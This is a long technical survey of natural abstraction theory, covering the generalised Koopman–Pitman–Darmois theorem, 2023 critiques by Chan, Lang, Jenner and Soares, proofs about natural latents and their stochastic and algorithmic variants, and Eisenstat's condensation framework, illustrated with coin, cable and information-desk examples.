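A different theorem shows what form the probabilities must take if a small summary exists. Statisticians call a summary of data sufficient if it contains everything in the data that bears on an unknown parameter. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads and the number of tosses are sufficient, and the order of the results is irrelevant. For a normal distribution, the sample's mean and variance are sufficient, however large the sample is.

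Few distributions are so convenient. The Cauchy distribution has a bell-shaped curve with much heavier tails, and to estimate its centre without losing information one must keep essentially the whole list of measurements. The Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which dates from the 1930s, explains the difference. For independent samples from a single distribution, a sufficient summary of fixed size exists only if the distribution belongs to an exponential family:

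P(X|Θ) = (1/Z(Θ)) · exp(f(Θ) · Σ g(Xi)) · Π h(Xi)

Here Θ is the unknown parameter, and Z(Θ) makes the probabilities add up to 1. The data and the parameter appear together only in the exponential, where Σ g(Xi) is the summary. For a coin that lands heads with probability p, f is ln(p/(1 − p)) and g is 1 for heads and 0 for tails. The sum is therefore the number of heads.

The theorem has some less obvious conditions. The range of possible data must not depend on the parameter, as a reader pointed out in a comment on *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth's essay extending the theorem. For example, if numbers are drawn uniformly between 0 and an unknown θ, the largest number drawn is a sufficient summary, even though these distributions are not an exponential family. Another reader asked what "dimension" means, since one can pack a long list of numbers into the digits of a single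 number. The theorem needs to rule out such tricks, usually by requiring the summary to be a smooth function of the data.

In *Generalizing Koopman-Pitman-Darmois*, Wentworth drops the requirement that the samples be independent and identically distributed. Variables may depend on each other, as long as each interacts directly with only a few others. If a sufficient summary of D numbers exists, almost all the variables must still fit the exponential form. When the variables are independent but have different distributions, at most D of them can be exceptions. In a Bayes net, there are fewer than k²D exceptions if no variable's Markov blanket (the set of variables that separates it from the rest of the network) contains more than k variables. Wentworth gives k = 6 for a circuit of simple logic gates, so a ten-number summary of a million-gate circuit would allow fewer than 360 exceptions.

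The proof takes the logarithm of the probability of the data. When interactions are sparse, this probability is a product of many factors, each involving only a few variables, so its logarithm is a sum. If D numbers determine this sum for all values of the variables, then the terms outside a few neighbourhoods can affect it only through at most D totals, which are the Σ g(Xi) in the formula.

If natural abstractions had turned out to have this form, a program could have stored each one as a few features and weights instead of a full probability distribution. Physicists already describe gases this way, with probabilities that fall exponentially as energy rises. Wentworth hoped to prove that redundant information always leads to exponential families, but he later told Chan, Lang and Jenner that his proof was wrong and that he had no other evidence for the claim as he had stated it.

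Exponential families are a narrow class, and statisticians routinely use much richer ones. Persi Diaconis considered this a paradox, as Cook reports in *Sufficient statistic paradox* (2020). Part of the answer is that other assumptions lead to other families. *Generalized Fisher-Darmois-Koopman-Pitman Theorem and Rao-Blackwell Type Estimators for Power-Law Distributions* (2022) replaces the ordinary likelihood with alternatives from robust statistics, and the distributions with a fixed number of sufficient statistics then form power-law families. *KPD is a weak obstruction* constructs models, also including power laws, in which the observations are not independent but a fixed-size summary still suffices.

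These last models don't refute Wentworth's theorem. They treat all observations alike, so if any two interact directly then every pair does, and the network is not sparse. His result therefore depends mostly on sparsity, as he says.

### Two reviews in 2023

Chan, Lang and Jenner formally proved the Telephone theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, though they left some technical conditions of the second unsettled. They gave only sketches of the redundancy results because they weren't sure those results could be proved.

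According to their review, these theorems are far from establishing the natural abstraction hypothesis. A gear's rotational speed ω and its temperature T are both redundant, but so is any combination of them, such as ω²T³. People use speed and temperature as concepts but have no word for ω²T³. Even if every natural abstraction is a function of redundant information, something else must explain why minds choose a few of those functions and ignore the rest. The theorems also don't address how a mind would represent its abstractions, and nobody had shown that the redundant information in a realistic system is small.

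The reviewers also objected that the definitions depend on how one divides the world into variables. Wentworth replied that the locality of physics strongly favours some divisions, since it makes no sense to use variables that mix the states of five widely separated patches of space. One reviewer was unconvinced, because physicists often describe many particles by their centre of mass and each particle's displacement from it, and the centre of mass depends on every particle.

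Wentworth agreed with the reviewers on most other technical points. He said he had been overexcited in one of the claims they quoted, and that his habit of assuming there are few conserved quantities came from physical intuition and was arguably wrong in general. He defended his informality by arguing that formal detail is wasted until one has found the right formulation. The reviewers shared his priorities but thought greater precision would help him find that formulation sooner.

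Nate Soares had pursued similar ideas at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and hoped that Wentworth's mathematics would explain how a concept like "window" could resemble a concept like "energy". Wentworth gave him a version of the redundancy theorem for an infinite collection of variables. It stated that, given everything that survives resampling, any finite amount of information about the system becomes independent of the variables far enough along any sequence. Soares found a counterexample that repeated the same variable. Wentworth answered that the variables must not repeat, so there must be infinitely many of them.

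Soares then constructed a case in which the mutual information in the infinite system differs from the limit of its values as finite systems grow. We may therefore learn nothing about even a very large finite collection from the infinite answer, and the world contains only finitely many windows. Soares didn't doubt the theorem, but he thought this defect defeated its purpose. The stick example partly supports his complaint, because with any finite number of measurements, resampling eventually erases the length, which the theory should identify as the abstraction.

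He also argued that the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem assumes what most needs explaining. Wentworth had thought it was enough for Θ, the information connecting distant parts of a system, to be small. The theorem also requires a small summary, G, of what the observations reveal about Θ. The Cauchy distribution shows that the two requirements differ, because its centre is a single number but no summary of fixed size captures everything the observations reveal about it. Wentworth agreed that this was a large gap and admitted that he had kept forgetting to distinguish the two.

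Soares also summarises a dialogue he wrote based on a conversation with Wentworth. It concerns Wentworth's claim that markets are a better model of intelligence than single agents because a market will sometimes pass up a certain gain. An alien offers a market made up of Alice and Bob a deal in which Alice loses $1 and Bob gains $3, and Alice refuses. The alien then offers the same deal with the roles reversed, and Bob refuses. Each would have been $2 better off if they had accepted both. Soares objects that capable reasoners would accept both deals and even things out between themselves, or sign a contract before they knew whom each offer would favour.

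Soares reports that Wentworth changed his mind during the original conversation, after more abstract arguments had failed to persuade him. Wentworth confirmed that the dialogue did not misrepresent him in any important way. The example concerns agents and does not bear directly on the Telephone theorem. Soares used it to illustrate his broader suspicion that Wentworth's general claims tend to fail once someone reduces them to a minimal case, but he acknowledged that he had no comparably short refutation of the work on abstraction.

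Soares considered whether Wentworth had meant his theorems only as suggestive, but Wentworth read a draft and rejected that reading. He explained in a comment that he and Soares had talked when his own estimate of how widely the mathematics applied was at a peak, and that he had underestimated how hard it would be to extend it to finite systems. Natural latents, the definition that Wentworth and Lorell now use, apply to a finite set of variables from the start.

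## Proofs about natural latents

Two observed variables are enough to define a natural latent, and the definition measures in bits how far a candidate falls short.

### The two conditions

Let X1 and X2 be two pieces of the world, such as two batches of coin tosses or two patches of a photograph. A latent variable Λ mediates between them if someone who knows Λ can learn almost nothing more about one piece from the other:

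I(X1;X2|Λ) ≤ a

Λ is redundant if either piece on its own almost determines it:

H(Λ|X1) ≤ b and H(Λ|X2) ≤ c

The errors a, b and c are in bits and are zero in the exact case. A natural latent meets both conditions. Wentworth and Lorell illustrate redundancy with the colour of a bicycle, which someone can work out from any small patch of a picture of it.

Either condition is easy to meet alone. A copy of X1 mediates perfectly, like Bob's copy of the first coin toss. A constant, such as the number 7, is perfectly redundant. Meeting both is harder because the latent must include everything the two pieces share and nothing else.

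### Every mediator determines every redundant latent

Suppose Λ mediates with error a, and a second latent, Λ′, is redundant with errors b and c. The central theorem puts a limit on how uncertain someone who knows Λ can be about Λ′:

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ a + b + c

Wentworth and Lorell picture the mediator as the only route by which information can pass between X1 and X2. Since X1 and X2 both contain Λ′, it must have passed through the mediator and can be found there.

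The proof takes two steps. Someone who knows Λ and wants to know Λ′ could look at X1. This would save them I(Λ′;X1|Λ) bits, and they would then have at most b bits of uncertainty left, because X1 alone leaves no more than that. Therefore

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ I(Λ′;X1|Λ) + b

The second step limits the saving. X1 can't reveal more about Λ′ than it reveals about Λ′ and X2 together, and the chain rule for mutual information splits that larger quantity into two parts:

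I(Λ′;X1|Λ) ≤ I(X2;X1|Λ) + I(Λ′;X1|X2,Λ)

The first part is at most a, because Λ mediates. The second is at most c, because X2 already leaves only c bits of uncertainty about Λ′. The saving is therefore at most a + c, and adding b gives the theorem.

Wentworth and Lorell state the bound as the mediation error plus twice the redundancy error, using one figure for both b and c. Keeping b and c separate can give a tighter bound. In their example of the medians of 1,000 coin tosses, let Λ be the coin's bias and Λ′ the median of the first batch. Then a and b are zero, and c is the 0.058 bits of uncertainty about Λ′ that the second batch leaves. Their formula limits the uncertainty about the median to about 0.12 bits, while a + b + c limits it to 0.058. They leave this improvement as an exercise for the reader.

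The set-up with Alice and Bob assumes that Bob's latent mediates. By the theorem, if Alice's latent is natural, any latent Bob might use determines it. A natural latent is therefore the smallest mediator, since every other mediator determines it. It is also the largest redundant latent, since it mediates and so determines every other redundant latent. If Bob's latent is natural too, each determines the other, so they are the same concept under different labels.

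The median shows why Alice needs both conditions. It is very nearly redundant, so the bias almost determines it, but it doesn't mediate, because someone who knows only that heads came up more often can still learn from the first batch whether to expect 600 or 900 heads in the second. A reasoner who worked with medians couldn't express other reasoners' concepts, although they could express the median.

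*(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* (2024), which introduced this version of the conditions, left open whether low conditional entropy implies that some function of one latent equals the other with high probability. It does. By a standard inequality, the best guess of one latent from the other is wrong with probability at most half the conditional entropy in bits. If the conditional entropy is 0.1 bits, the guess is wrong at most 5% of the time.

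### A coin with two possible biases

Suppose a coin lands heads with probability 0.2 or 0.8, and each is equally likely. X1 and X2 are separate batches of tosses, and Alice's latent is the bias. Mediation is exact because the batches are independent given the bias. The redundancy error depends on how well a single batch reveals the bias. One toss reduces the uncertainty about the bias from 1 bit to 0.72 bits, and five tosses reduce it to 0.24 bits. The table shows what the theorem guarantees whenever Bob's latent mediates exactly.

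| Tosses in each batch | Uncertainty after one batch (bits) | Bound on uncertainty given Bob's latent (bits) | Best guess wrong at most |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.72 | 1.44 | no guarantee |
| 3 | 0.41 | 0.81 | 41% |
| 5 | 0.24 | 0.47 | 24% |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 7% |

With single tosses the bound is useless, since it exceeds the 1 bit that the bias contains. It improves quickly with longer batches, because they rarely leave both biases plausible.

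### Why a weaker condition won't do

Wentworth and Lorell also prove the converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that her latent is a function of Bob's, whichever mediating latent he uses. His latent could be a copy of X1, so hers must be a function of X1. It could also be a copy of X2, so hers must be a function of X2 as well. These two requirements make up the redundancy condition, and the set-up already requires her latent to mediate, so only a natural latent can give her the guarantee.

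The converse also holds approximately. If the uncertainty left about Alice's latent must never exceed some number of bits, then neither redundancy error may exceed that number. For the coin with five-toss batches, a Bob who copies X1 leaves 0.24 bits of uncertainty about Alice's bias. The most uncertainty that any exact mediator can leave is therefore between 0.24 and 0.47 bits.

The argument relies on allowing Bob some odd concepts. For example, Bob could use the raw left half of a photograph as his only explanation of the right half, though nobody expects a real mind to do this. Wentworth and Lorell therefore limit their claim that these conditions are the most general to cases where Bob has no further constraints. If someone showed that real learners never use such latents, Alice might be able to translate concepts that aren't natural latents. Condensation takes a more general approach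 and compares whole sets of latents with different scopes.

### When a natural latent exists

The theorem doesn't show that Alice has a natural latent. An exact natural latent exists only if some function of X1 always equals some function of X2 (redundancy) and X1 and X2 are independent given that shared value (mediation).

For example, suppose two variables each take a value from 1 to 4. Half the time both are drawn independently from 1 and 2, and the other half from 3 and 4. A table of the joint probabilities then splits into two square blocks, with zeros everywhere else. The label of the block, low or high, is the natural latent. If a pair such as (2, 3) becomes possible, someone who sees a 2 can no longer be certain of the block, and there is no longer an exact natural latent. If the pair is rare enough, the label is still a natural latent to a good approximation. This is why Wentworth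 and Lorell expect the interesting cases to be approximate.

They also describe how natural latents arise in a chain of influences. If, after some number of steps, one part of the original state has almost certainly survived and the rest has become random, the surviving part is a natural latent between the first state and the last. This is a finite-distance counterpart to the Telephone theorem. For example, if players whisper a two-bit message down a line and each player flips the second bit one time in ten, the first bit is exactly redundant between the original and the tenth player's version, and its mediation error is 0.01 bits.

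The careful players, who flip the second bit one time in a thousand, show how the right latent can change with distance. The whole message is natural to within about 0.01 bits after one step, and the first bit alone is natural to within about the same error after 1,000 steps. After 100 steps, neither latent is satisfactory, because the first bit leaves 0.56 bits of shared information unexplained and someone who hears the hundredth player is 0.44 bits short of knowing the whole message.

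### More than two pieces

With many pieces, redundancy can be strong or weak. Strong redundancy requires that any one piece alone determine the latent. Weak redundancy requires only that the remaining pieces determine it when any one is removed. The discussion of Wentworth and Lorell's original mathematics uses the example of an average over a sample of people. Individuals vary widely, so no single person reveals the average, but dropping one person from the sample hardly changes it.

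The weak form admits more latents, including some that nobody would call summaries. In the display with three windows, the third shows whether the first two differ. Any two windows are independent, so only a constant could be a function of each window, and no latent is natural in the strong sense. But any two windows determine the third, so the complete state of the display is weakly redundant. It also mediates, because someone who knows it has nothing left to learn. The complete state is therefore a natural latent in the weak sense, even though it includes everything there is to observe. Bob must be able to translate it, because a latent can make all three windows independent only by fixing every one of them.

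The weak form also has a looser bound. Suppose mediation is exact and losing any one of n pieces leaves at most e bits of uncertainty about the latent. Repeating the proof for each piece gives a bound of n × e. If we treat ten tosses of the two-bias coin as ten pieces, nine tosses leave 0.084 bits of uncertainty, so the bound is 0.84 bits. Grouping the tosses into two batches of five lowers the bound to 0.47 bits. Wentworth and Lorell recommend grouping for this reason, and suggest treating 1,000 rolls of a die as two pieces of 500.

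In the strong form, where any one piece determines Alice's latent, Bob's latent has to mediate between only two of the pieces, whereas with weak redundancy it has to mediate among all of them.

### Latents that contain noise

Many ordinary latents aren't functions of what anyone observes. No finite batch of tosses determines a coin's bias to unlimited precision. The March 2025 version of Wentworth and Lorell's paper allows for this with a stochastic form of the conditions. Mediation is unchanged, but redundancy now requires only that each piece add little to what the other reveals about the latent:

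I(Λ;X1|X2) ≤ b and I(Λ;X2|X1) ≤ c

With more pieces, the condition requires each to add little to what all the others together reveal, which is again the weak form. In the two-bias example with single tosses, the stochastic error is 0.18 bits, compared with 0.72 for the deterministic form. The second toss adds little to the first, although the two together still leave the bias quite uncertain.

The guarantee is weaker in return. Alice can no longer expect Bob's latent to determine hers, because hers may contain noise, such as the result of a private coin toss. She can only hope that her latent contains no information about X that his lacks.

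Even this can fail. Suppose X1 and X2 are independent fair bits. Alice's latent is a private coin toss, N, and Bob's is X1 xor N, which is 1 when her toss differs from X1. Neither latent by itself gives any information about X1 or X2, so both satisfy the stochastic conditions perfectly. But anyone who has both can work out X1, so Alice's latent adds a full bit of information about X to what Bob's contains.

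Wentworth and Lorell exclude such cases by assuming that the two latents are independent given X. Alice can always arrange this by discarding her latent's value and drawing a new one from its distribution given X, using her own random numbers. The deterministic form doesn't need the assumption, because a latent that X determines has no randomness left, given X, to share with Bob's.

In the background to the September version, Wentworth and Lorell called their original paper mediocre and blamed the stochastic conditions, which added a confusing caveat to every result. They had kept those conditions because they feared the deterministic ones would apply to too little of the real world.

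### Can the noise always be removed?

That fear would be unfounded if every stochastic natural latent came with a deterministic one that was nearly as good. This is true in the exact case, because an exact stochastic natural latent can exist only if the table of joint probabilities splits into blocks, and the label of the block is then a deterministic natural latent.

A reader of *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), where ∃ means "there exists", offered an everyday example. The temperature affects whether a mirror is foggy and whether a person has goose pimples. Someone who knows the temperature learns nothing about the mirror from the person's skin, and someone who has seen the mirror learns little more about the temperature from the skin. The temperature remains uncertain after both observations, so it is only a stochastic latent. The deterministic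 version would be roughly whether the temperature is in the range where mirrors fog. Another reader pointed out that the example works only if the skin and the mirror react over about the same range.

Wentworth and Lorell offered a reward for a general proof in April 2025, in *$500 Bounty Problem*. One suggestion there was to write the latent as a string of binary digits and keep only the first, assuming the later digits are mostly noise. The hard part is showing that some such simplification always exists and never adds much error.

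In August 2025, they announced a proof. It began by redrawing the latent from one of the two observed variables, which makes one redundancy condition hold exactly. It then considered latents for which reducing any of the three errors would increase another, and showed that the values of such a latent could be merged into clean groups. Because of this result, they rewrote their paper around deterministic latents. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that the proof used an invalid argument to show that redrawing keeps the other errors small. The translation theorem in the September paper didn't depend on this proof, but it was again uncertain how many situations the theorem covered.

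Lorell announced a new proof a year later in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic* (2026). He had spent about a month using large language models to write it in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. For any two variables with finitely many values, and any latent Λ, there is a function Γ of the variables such that

I(X1;X2|Γ) + H(Γ|X1) + H(Γ|X2) ≤ C × [I(X1;X2|Λ) + I(Λ;X1|X2) + I(Λ;X2|X1)]

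The constant C is the same for every distribution. Lorell's first value for it was 1,771, and contributors to the discussion reduced this to 698 and then to 96. Another contributor reported that it can't be lower than 1.948. Lorell's numerical experiments suggest that the true value is around 2.

The strength of the theorem's guarantee depends on the size of C. With five-toss batches of the two-bias coin, the stochastic errors add up to about 0.34 bits. With C at 96, the theorem guarantees only a deterministic latent with a total error below 33 bits, although the bias itself contains only one bit. If C were 2, the error would be guaranteed to be below 0.7 bits. For now, the guarantee is useful only when the stochastic latent's total error is tiny, perhaps a thousandth of a bit.

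Lorell calls his proof "not suitable for even impolite human company", so readers had reason to be careful about it. One warned that a language model can prove something other than the intended statement. Lean guarantees that the conclusion follows, but people still have to check that it is the conclusion they meant. Another contributor had written the conjecture in Lean by hand before the announcement, and Lorell's proof, with a little connecting code, proved that version too. This makes an error in the statement unlikely, though the proof still lacks the insight that a short one might provide.

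The discussion also produced a version for any number of variables, with a bound that depends on how many there are, and a counterexample to a stronger claim. One contributor had hoped to find a deterministic latent that mediated at least as well as the stochastic one, with a redundancy error at most a constant factor larger. Claude Opus 5, a language model that another reader consulted, found a case where this is impossible. X1 is a fair bit, and X2 is a copy with occasional errors. The stochastic latent reveals X1 one time in a hundred and is otherwise blank. It explains slightly more of the connection between X1 and X2 than a constant would, and adds very little redundancy error. A deterministic latent can't reveal X1 only occasionally, and any that isn't constant has at least a hundred times the redundancy error. This ratio grows without limit as the stochastic latent reveals X1 less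 often. The proved theorem still holds because it compares total errors, so a large gain in redundancy can offset a small loss in mediation.

### Programs in place of probabilities

Alice and Bob need probabilities to calculate an entropy, but people also recognise shared structure in a handful of particular objects. *A Solomonoff Inductor Walks Into a Bar* (2024) applies the theory to such cases. A Solomonoff inductor is an idealised reasoner that explains its data by the shortest programs that produce them. In the paper's example, one enters a foreign bar, points to an unfamiliar drink on another table and orders "one of those". The bartender, also a Solomonoff inductor, brings a different glass of liquid, which is what the customer expected. The problem is to explain how they agreed on the category after so little communication.

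Each drink is a string of data, xi. A fixed computer produces xi when given two inputs, a shared part Λ and a part φi specific to that drink. Mediation now means that Λ and all the φi together are close to the shortest description of the whole collection. Redundancy means that, for each drink, Λ and φi are close to the shortest description of that drink by itself.

Suppose three files each begin with the same 1,000 random bits and continue with 500 random bits of their own. If Λ is the shared beginning, describing all three files takes 2,500 bits and describing any one takes 1,500, and neither description can be shortened by more than a few bits. An empty Λ would fail mediation, since describing the three files would then take 4,500 bits. A Λ that also included the private part of the first file would fail redundancy, since describing the second file by itself would then take 2,000 bits.

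The theorem carries over with Kolmogorov complexity in place of entropy. If Λ satisfies mediation to within ε bits and Λ′ satisfies redundancy to within ε′, then

K(Λ′|Λ) ≤ O(ε + ε′ + log K(x))

Here K(Λ′|Λ) is the length of the shortest program that computes Λ′ from Λ, K(x) is the complexity of the whole collection, and O(...) means "at most a constant multiple of". When both latents are natural, short programs can compute each from the other.

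A bar serves more than one kind of drink, so the customer and the bartender must also agree on how to group them. In the essay's example, drinks 1, 2, 5 and 7 share one natural latent, 3 and 4 share another, and 6 and 8 share a third, with nothing in common between the groups. Only one grouping is then possible, because drinks must go together exactly when they share information. Both inductors will find this grouping if they look for it. Real drinks in different categories do have things in common, such as being liquid. According to the essay, both inductors already know such things, and the conditions have to hold only for what this background knowledge doesn't explain.

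In this version the two reasoners can hold different probabilities, but they must use the same computer and background knowledge, and must already have divided the scene into the same individual drinks. The essay calls this last assumption its most egregious simplification.

It also makes it easy to see that the theorem ignores how much computation a translation takes. No general procedure can find shortest programs, and a short translation program may take impractically long to run. The probabilistic theorem has the same limitation. Suppose X1 and X2 both display the product of two enormous prime numbers. Bob's latent is the product and Alice's is the pair of primes. Each determines the other, so the conditional entropies are zero and both latents are natural. The theorem guarantees that Bob's concept can be translated into Alice's, but doing so would require factorising the product, which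 may be beyond any computer that anyone can build.

### When the predictions differ slightly

The probabilistic theorem assumes that Alice and Bob make exactly the same predictions, which no two real minds do. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (2024) shows that their latents can be very different even when their predictions are nearly equal, as measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence.

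The counterexample is a cable that carries a random message of a million bits. X1 is the message sent and X2 is the message received. If the cable works, X2 is identical to X1, and if it is broken, X2 is unrelated random noise. Alice assigns a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, about one in 10¹⁵, to the cable being broken. Bob assigns that same probability to the cable working.

For Alice, X1 is a natural latent with an error of less than a billionth of a bit. For Bob, the two messages have practically nothing in common, so a constant is a natural latent with an equally small error. Alice's latent contains a million bits and Bob's contains none, but their predictions diverge by only about 50 bits in either direction, so 50 bits of evidence would persuade either of them of the other's view. If the message has N bits and the unlikely case has probability 2⁻ᴹ, the errors are about N/2ᴹ, the divergence is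 about M, and the latents differ by N bits. The gap between the latents can therefore grow exponentially with the divergence while both errors stay as small as one likes.

Fifty bits is small compared with a million, but a disagreement of that size means each agent is willing to bet a quadrillion to one against the other. Several readers doubted that a good theory should make the two agents' concepts agree. One gave the example of an experiment that decides between two theories of the brain. The result may take only a few words to report, but it can change how researchers divide up the whole subject. The same reader suggested that a sensible agent with two incompatible hypotheses would keep a separate set of concepts for each, rather than look for one latent to fit the average.

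These replies make the example less worrying for minds trained on similar data, but they don't repair the theorem. The essay considers other measures of closeness but expresses reluctance to give up the divergence because it fits so well with the rest of information theory. It also tries latents made by redrawing each observed variable given the others. In the cable example, Alice and Bob would then agree to within about 100 bits on what each value of the latent implies about the messages, but they would still disagree about which values to expect. A later addition proves a general bound for latents of this kind, but the bound grows with the number of variables, and the essay calls it mediocre.

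*A Robust Natural Latent Over A Mixed Distribution Is Natural* (2024) proves that if a latent over a mixture of several distributions stays natural when the mixture's weights change, it must be approximately natural for each distribution separately. The original motive was to explain what the redness of a marker pen has in common with the redness of a car. In a reader's example, an analyst averages several models of share prices and finds a latent for general market conditions. If one of the models is a random number generator, the latent will stop being natural when that model gets more weight.

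This test excludes both of the latents in the cable example. If the cable is as likely to be broken as not, the received message leaves about half a million bits of uncertainty about the message sent, so X1 is no longer redundant. A constant also fails, because it doesn't account for the messages matching half the time. But a latent passes if it equals the message when the two ends match and is blank when they don't. It mediates almost perfectly at any weighting, and someone who sees only one end of the cable has at most one bit of uncertainty about it, which is whether it is blank. Alice expects it to equal the message nearly always and Bob expects it to be blank nearly always, but they can define it in the same words. They can find it because each gives the other's hypothesis some probability, however small. A mind that had never considered the other hypothesis would have no reason to look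 for a latent that covers both.

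## Proofs about condensation

The theorems about natural latents deal with one shared quantity at a time, but ordinary knowledge has several levels of generality. A vet knows some things about all animals, some about dogs and some about one particular dog, and uses them together. Eisenstat's theory of condensation covers a collection of latents at once. Each latent has a scope, the set of questions it helps to answer. The problem is to divide information among the scopes so that nobody has to read more than their questions require.

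### The information desk

In *Condensation*, Demski explains the theory with a story about an information desk. Guests arrive with questions from a fixed list, often several at once. The clerks look everything up in notebooks, each tagged with one or more of the questions. After hearing all of a guest's questions, the clerk fetches every notebook tagged with any of them. The only goal is to minimise the amount of text the clerk fetches. Shelf space doesn't matter, and neither does the amount of thinking required, because the clerks follow written instructions as perfectly as a computer would.

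A notebook with several tags is useful when questions have something in common. For example, fluid mechanics and population dynamics both use differential equations. If each subject's notebook had its own chapter on them, the clerk would have to carry that chapter twice for a guest who asked about both subjects. A separate notebook on differential equations, tagged with both subjects, avoids this. The clerk must bring a notebook with every tag to the desk for every guest, so it should contain only what helps with every question, such as instructions for reading the other notebooks. A notebook with a single tag contains what is specific to one question.

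Ordinary compression aims instead to make the whole body of text as short as possible, and a reader usually has to unpack all of it to use any of it. Demski points out that the shortest program that prints some data could as easily be an incomprehensible mess as the beautiful scientific theory people sometimes imagine, since only length counts. In *Condensation and relevance*, he calls what condensation adds "local relevance" and notes that people sometimes call representations with this property symbolic.

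A small example shows how large the difference is. A fair coin chooses a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each drawn independently from the two words for that topic: "cow" and "horse" for animals, "chisel" and "saw" for tools. The guests ask what the first, second and third words are. Any one word contains 2 bits, one for the topic and one for the choice within it. Two words contain 3 bits rather than 4 because they share a topic, and all three contain 4 bits.

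The table shows how many bits the clerk must fetch under four ways of keeping the notebooks. In the last two, the topic has its own notebook.

| Words asked about | Bits in the answers | Everything in one notebook | One notebook per word | Topic tagged 1, 2 and 3 | Topic tagged 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 1 and 2 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| 2 and 3 | 3 | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
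| 1, 2 and 3 | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

The single notebook is perfectly compressed, but a guest who wants one word has to read all three. If the topic has its own notebook, tagged with all three questions, guests read exactly as much information as their answers contain, whatever they ask. If that notebook lacks the tag for word 1, the clerk doesn't fetch it when someone asks for word 1, so word 1's own notebook has to repeat the topic. Anyone who then asks about words 1 and 2 reads the topic twice. Condensing well therefore requires both finding the right shared information and tagging it with the right questions.

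The table also shows that keeping one notebook per question is not always perfect. Readers of *Condensation* had suspected that it was, in which case we would learn little about concepts from the theory. In the example, this arrangement takes 4 bits to store two words that together contain only 3. In general, it takes the sum of the answers' separate entropies, which equals their joint entropy for every set of questions only if the questions are independent of one another. The arrangement would always be perfect if guests asked only one question at a time, but they may ask several, which Demski says is crucial to the theory.

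### Counting the bits

In the probabilistic version of the theory, the questions become the given variables X1, ..., Xn. Each set A of given variables has a latent Y_A, which represents the contents of the notebook whose tags are exactly A. The set A is called the latent's scope. Three given variables allow seven scopes, but most latents can be constants, which correspond to blank notebooks. Eisenstat requires that the latents whose scope contains Xi together determine Xi, so that the clerk can always find the answer.

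For a set of questions S, the clerk fetches every Y_A whose scope A has at least one member in S. The simple score adds up the entropies H(Y_A) of these latents. But this is wasteful, because it charges for each notebook as if the clerk had to decode it without the others. Whenever the clerk fetches Y_A, they also fetch every latent whose scope contains all of A and more, so they can use those wider latents to decode it. The conditioned score takes advantage of this:

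score(S) = Σ H(Y_A | all Y_B with B strictly wider than A), summed over every A that meets S

Suppose there were four tool words instead of two, and the notebook for word 1 gave the word's position in its topic's list. If the topic is known, the position takes 1 bit for an animal and 2 bits for a tool, or 1.5 bits on average. If the topic is unknown, it takes 1.81 bits on average. Adding 1 bit for the topic gives word 1 a simple score of 2.81 and a conditioned score of 2.5, which equals the word's entropy.

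The conditioned score can never fall below the entropy of the answers. To prove this, put the latents that the clerk fetches for S in order, so that each comes after all the latents of wider scope. By the chain rule, the entropy of the whole collection is the sum of each latent's entropy given everything before it in the list. The conditioned score gives each latent only the help of the wider ones, so none of its terms can be smaller. The fetched latents also determine the answers, X_S. Therefore

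H(X_S) ≤ H(latents fetched for S) ≤ score(S)

The gap between the left and right sides is the waste, and it comes from two places. The notebooks may contain information that the answers don't reveal, which is the problem with keeping everything in one notebook. They may also overlap in ways that the wider notebooks don't explain, as when two words' notebooks both record the topic. In symbols,

score(S) − H(X_S) = H(latents fetched for S | X_S) + [score(S) − H(latents fetched for S)]

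### When nothing is wasted

A perfect condensation has no waste for any set of questions. Theorem 5.10 of Eisenstat's paper proves that a condensation is perfect exactly when two conditions hold. First, each latent is a function of any single given variable in its scope, just as seeing any one of the three words is enough to know the topic. Second, the latents form a Bayes net with arrows running from each latent to those of narrower scope.

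Both conditions follow from the formula for waste. If a guest asks only about Xi and the notebooks contain only what the answer reveals, Xi determines every latent whose scope includes it. If a guest asks about everything and the notebooks overlap only in what the wider ones explain, the probabilities of the latents multiply as the Bayes net requires. Conversely, when both conditions hold, both kinds of waste are zero for every set of questions.

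The first condition is hard to meet. In Demski's example of tosses of a biased coin, the bias is the latent shared by all the given variables. For the earlier coin with two possible biases, 0.2 and 0.8, the bias takes 1 bit and each toss, given the bias, takes 0.72 bits. A guest who asks about one toss needs 1.72 bits to get an answer that contains only 1 bit. The extra 0.72 bits equal the uncertainty about the bias that remains after one toss.

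Recording the tosses separately, with no notebook for the bias, takes 1 bit per toss. A bias notebook reduces this by 0.28 bits, which outweighs the notebook's own length only when a guest asks about at least four tosses at once. So the better arrangement depends on which questions guests tend to ask. This dependence disappears when a perfect condensation exists, because no other arrangement does better for any set of questions. It nearly disappears if each question concerns a batch of ten tosses, since one batch leaves only 0.07 bits of uncertainty about the bias.

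Eisenstat allows latents to contain information that the given variables lack. Demski reads this as the possibility of learning a concept that could not be defined in the old vocabulary. Perfect condensation rules out such extra information, since every latent must be a function of a given variable. Demski compares perfect condensation to guessing a machine's mechanism from its inputs and outputs, positing only the hidden states needed to explain its behaviour.

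### Why two perfect condensations agree

With two given variables there are only three latents: Y12, which is shared, and Y1 and Y2, which are private to X1 and X2. Perfection means that three equations hold:

H(Y12) + H(Y1|Y12) = H(X1)

H(Y12) + H(Y2|Y12) = H(X2)

H(Y12) + H(Y1|Y12) + H(Y2|Y12) = H(X1,X2)

Adding the equations for X1 and X2 and subtracting the one for both gives

H(Y12) = H(X1) + H(X2) − H(X1,X2) = I(X1;X2)

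The shared latent must therefore be exactly as large as the information the two answers share. Everyone who condenses the same variables perfectly gets a shared latent of this size, but its contents could still differ from one person to another.

Suppose these latents are Alice's, and Bob has another perfect condensation with the shared latent Z12. Theorem 5.10 implies that both X1 and X2 determine Z12. It also implies that Y1 and Y2 are independent given Y12. Since Y12 and Y1 determine X1, and Y12 and Y2 determine X2, someone who knows Y12 can learn nothing further about X2 from X1. But X1 reveals Z12, and Z12 is part of what X2 determines. If Y12 left any doubt about Z12, X1 would still reveal something about X2. Therefore

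H(Z12|Y12) ≤ I(X1;X2|Y12) = 0

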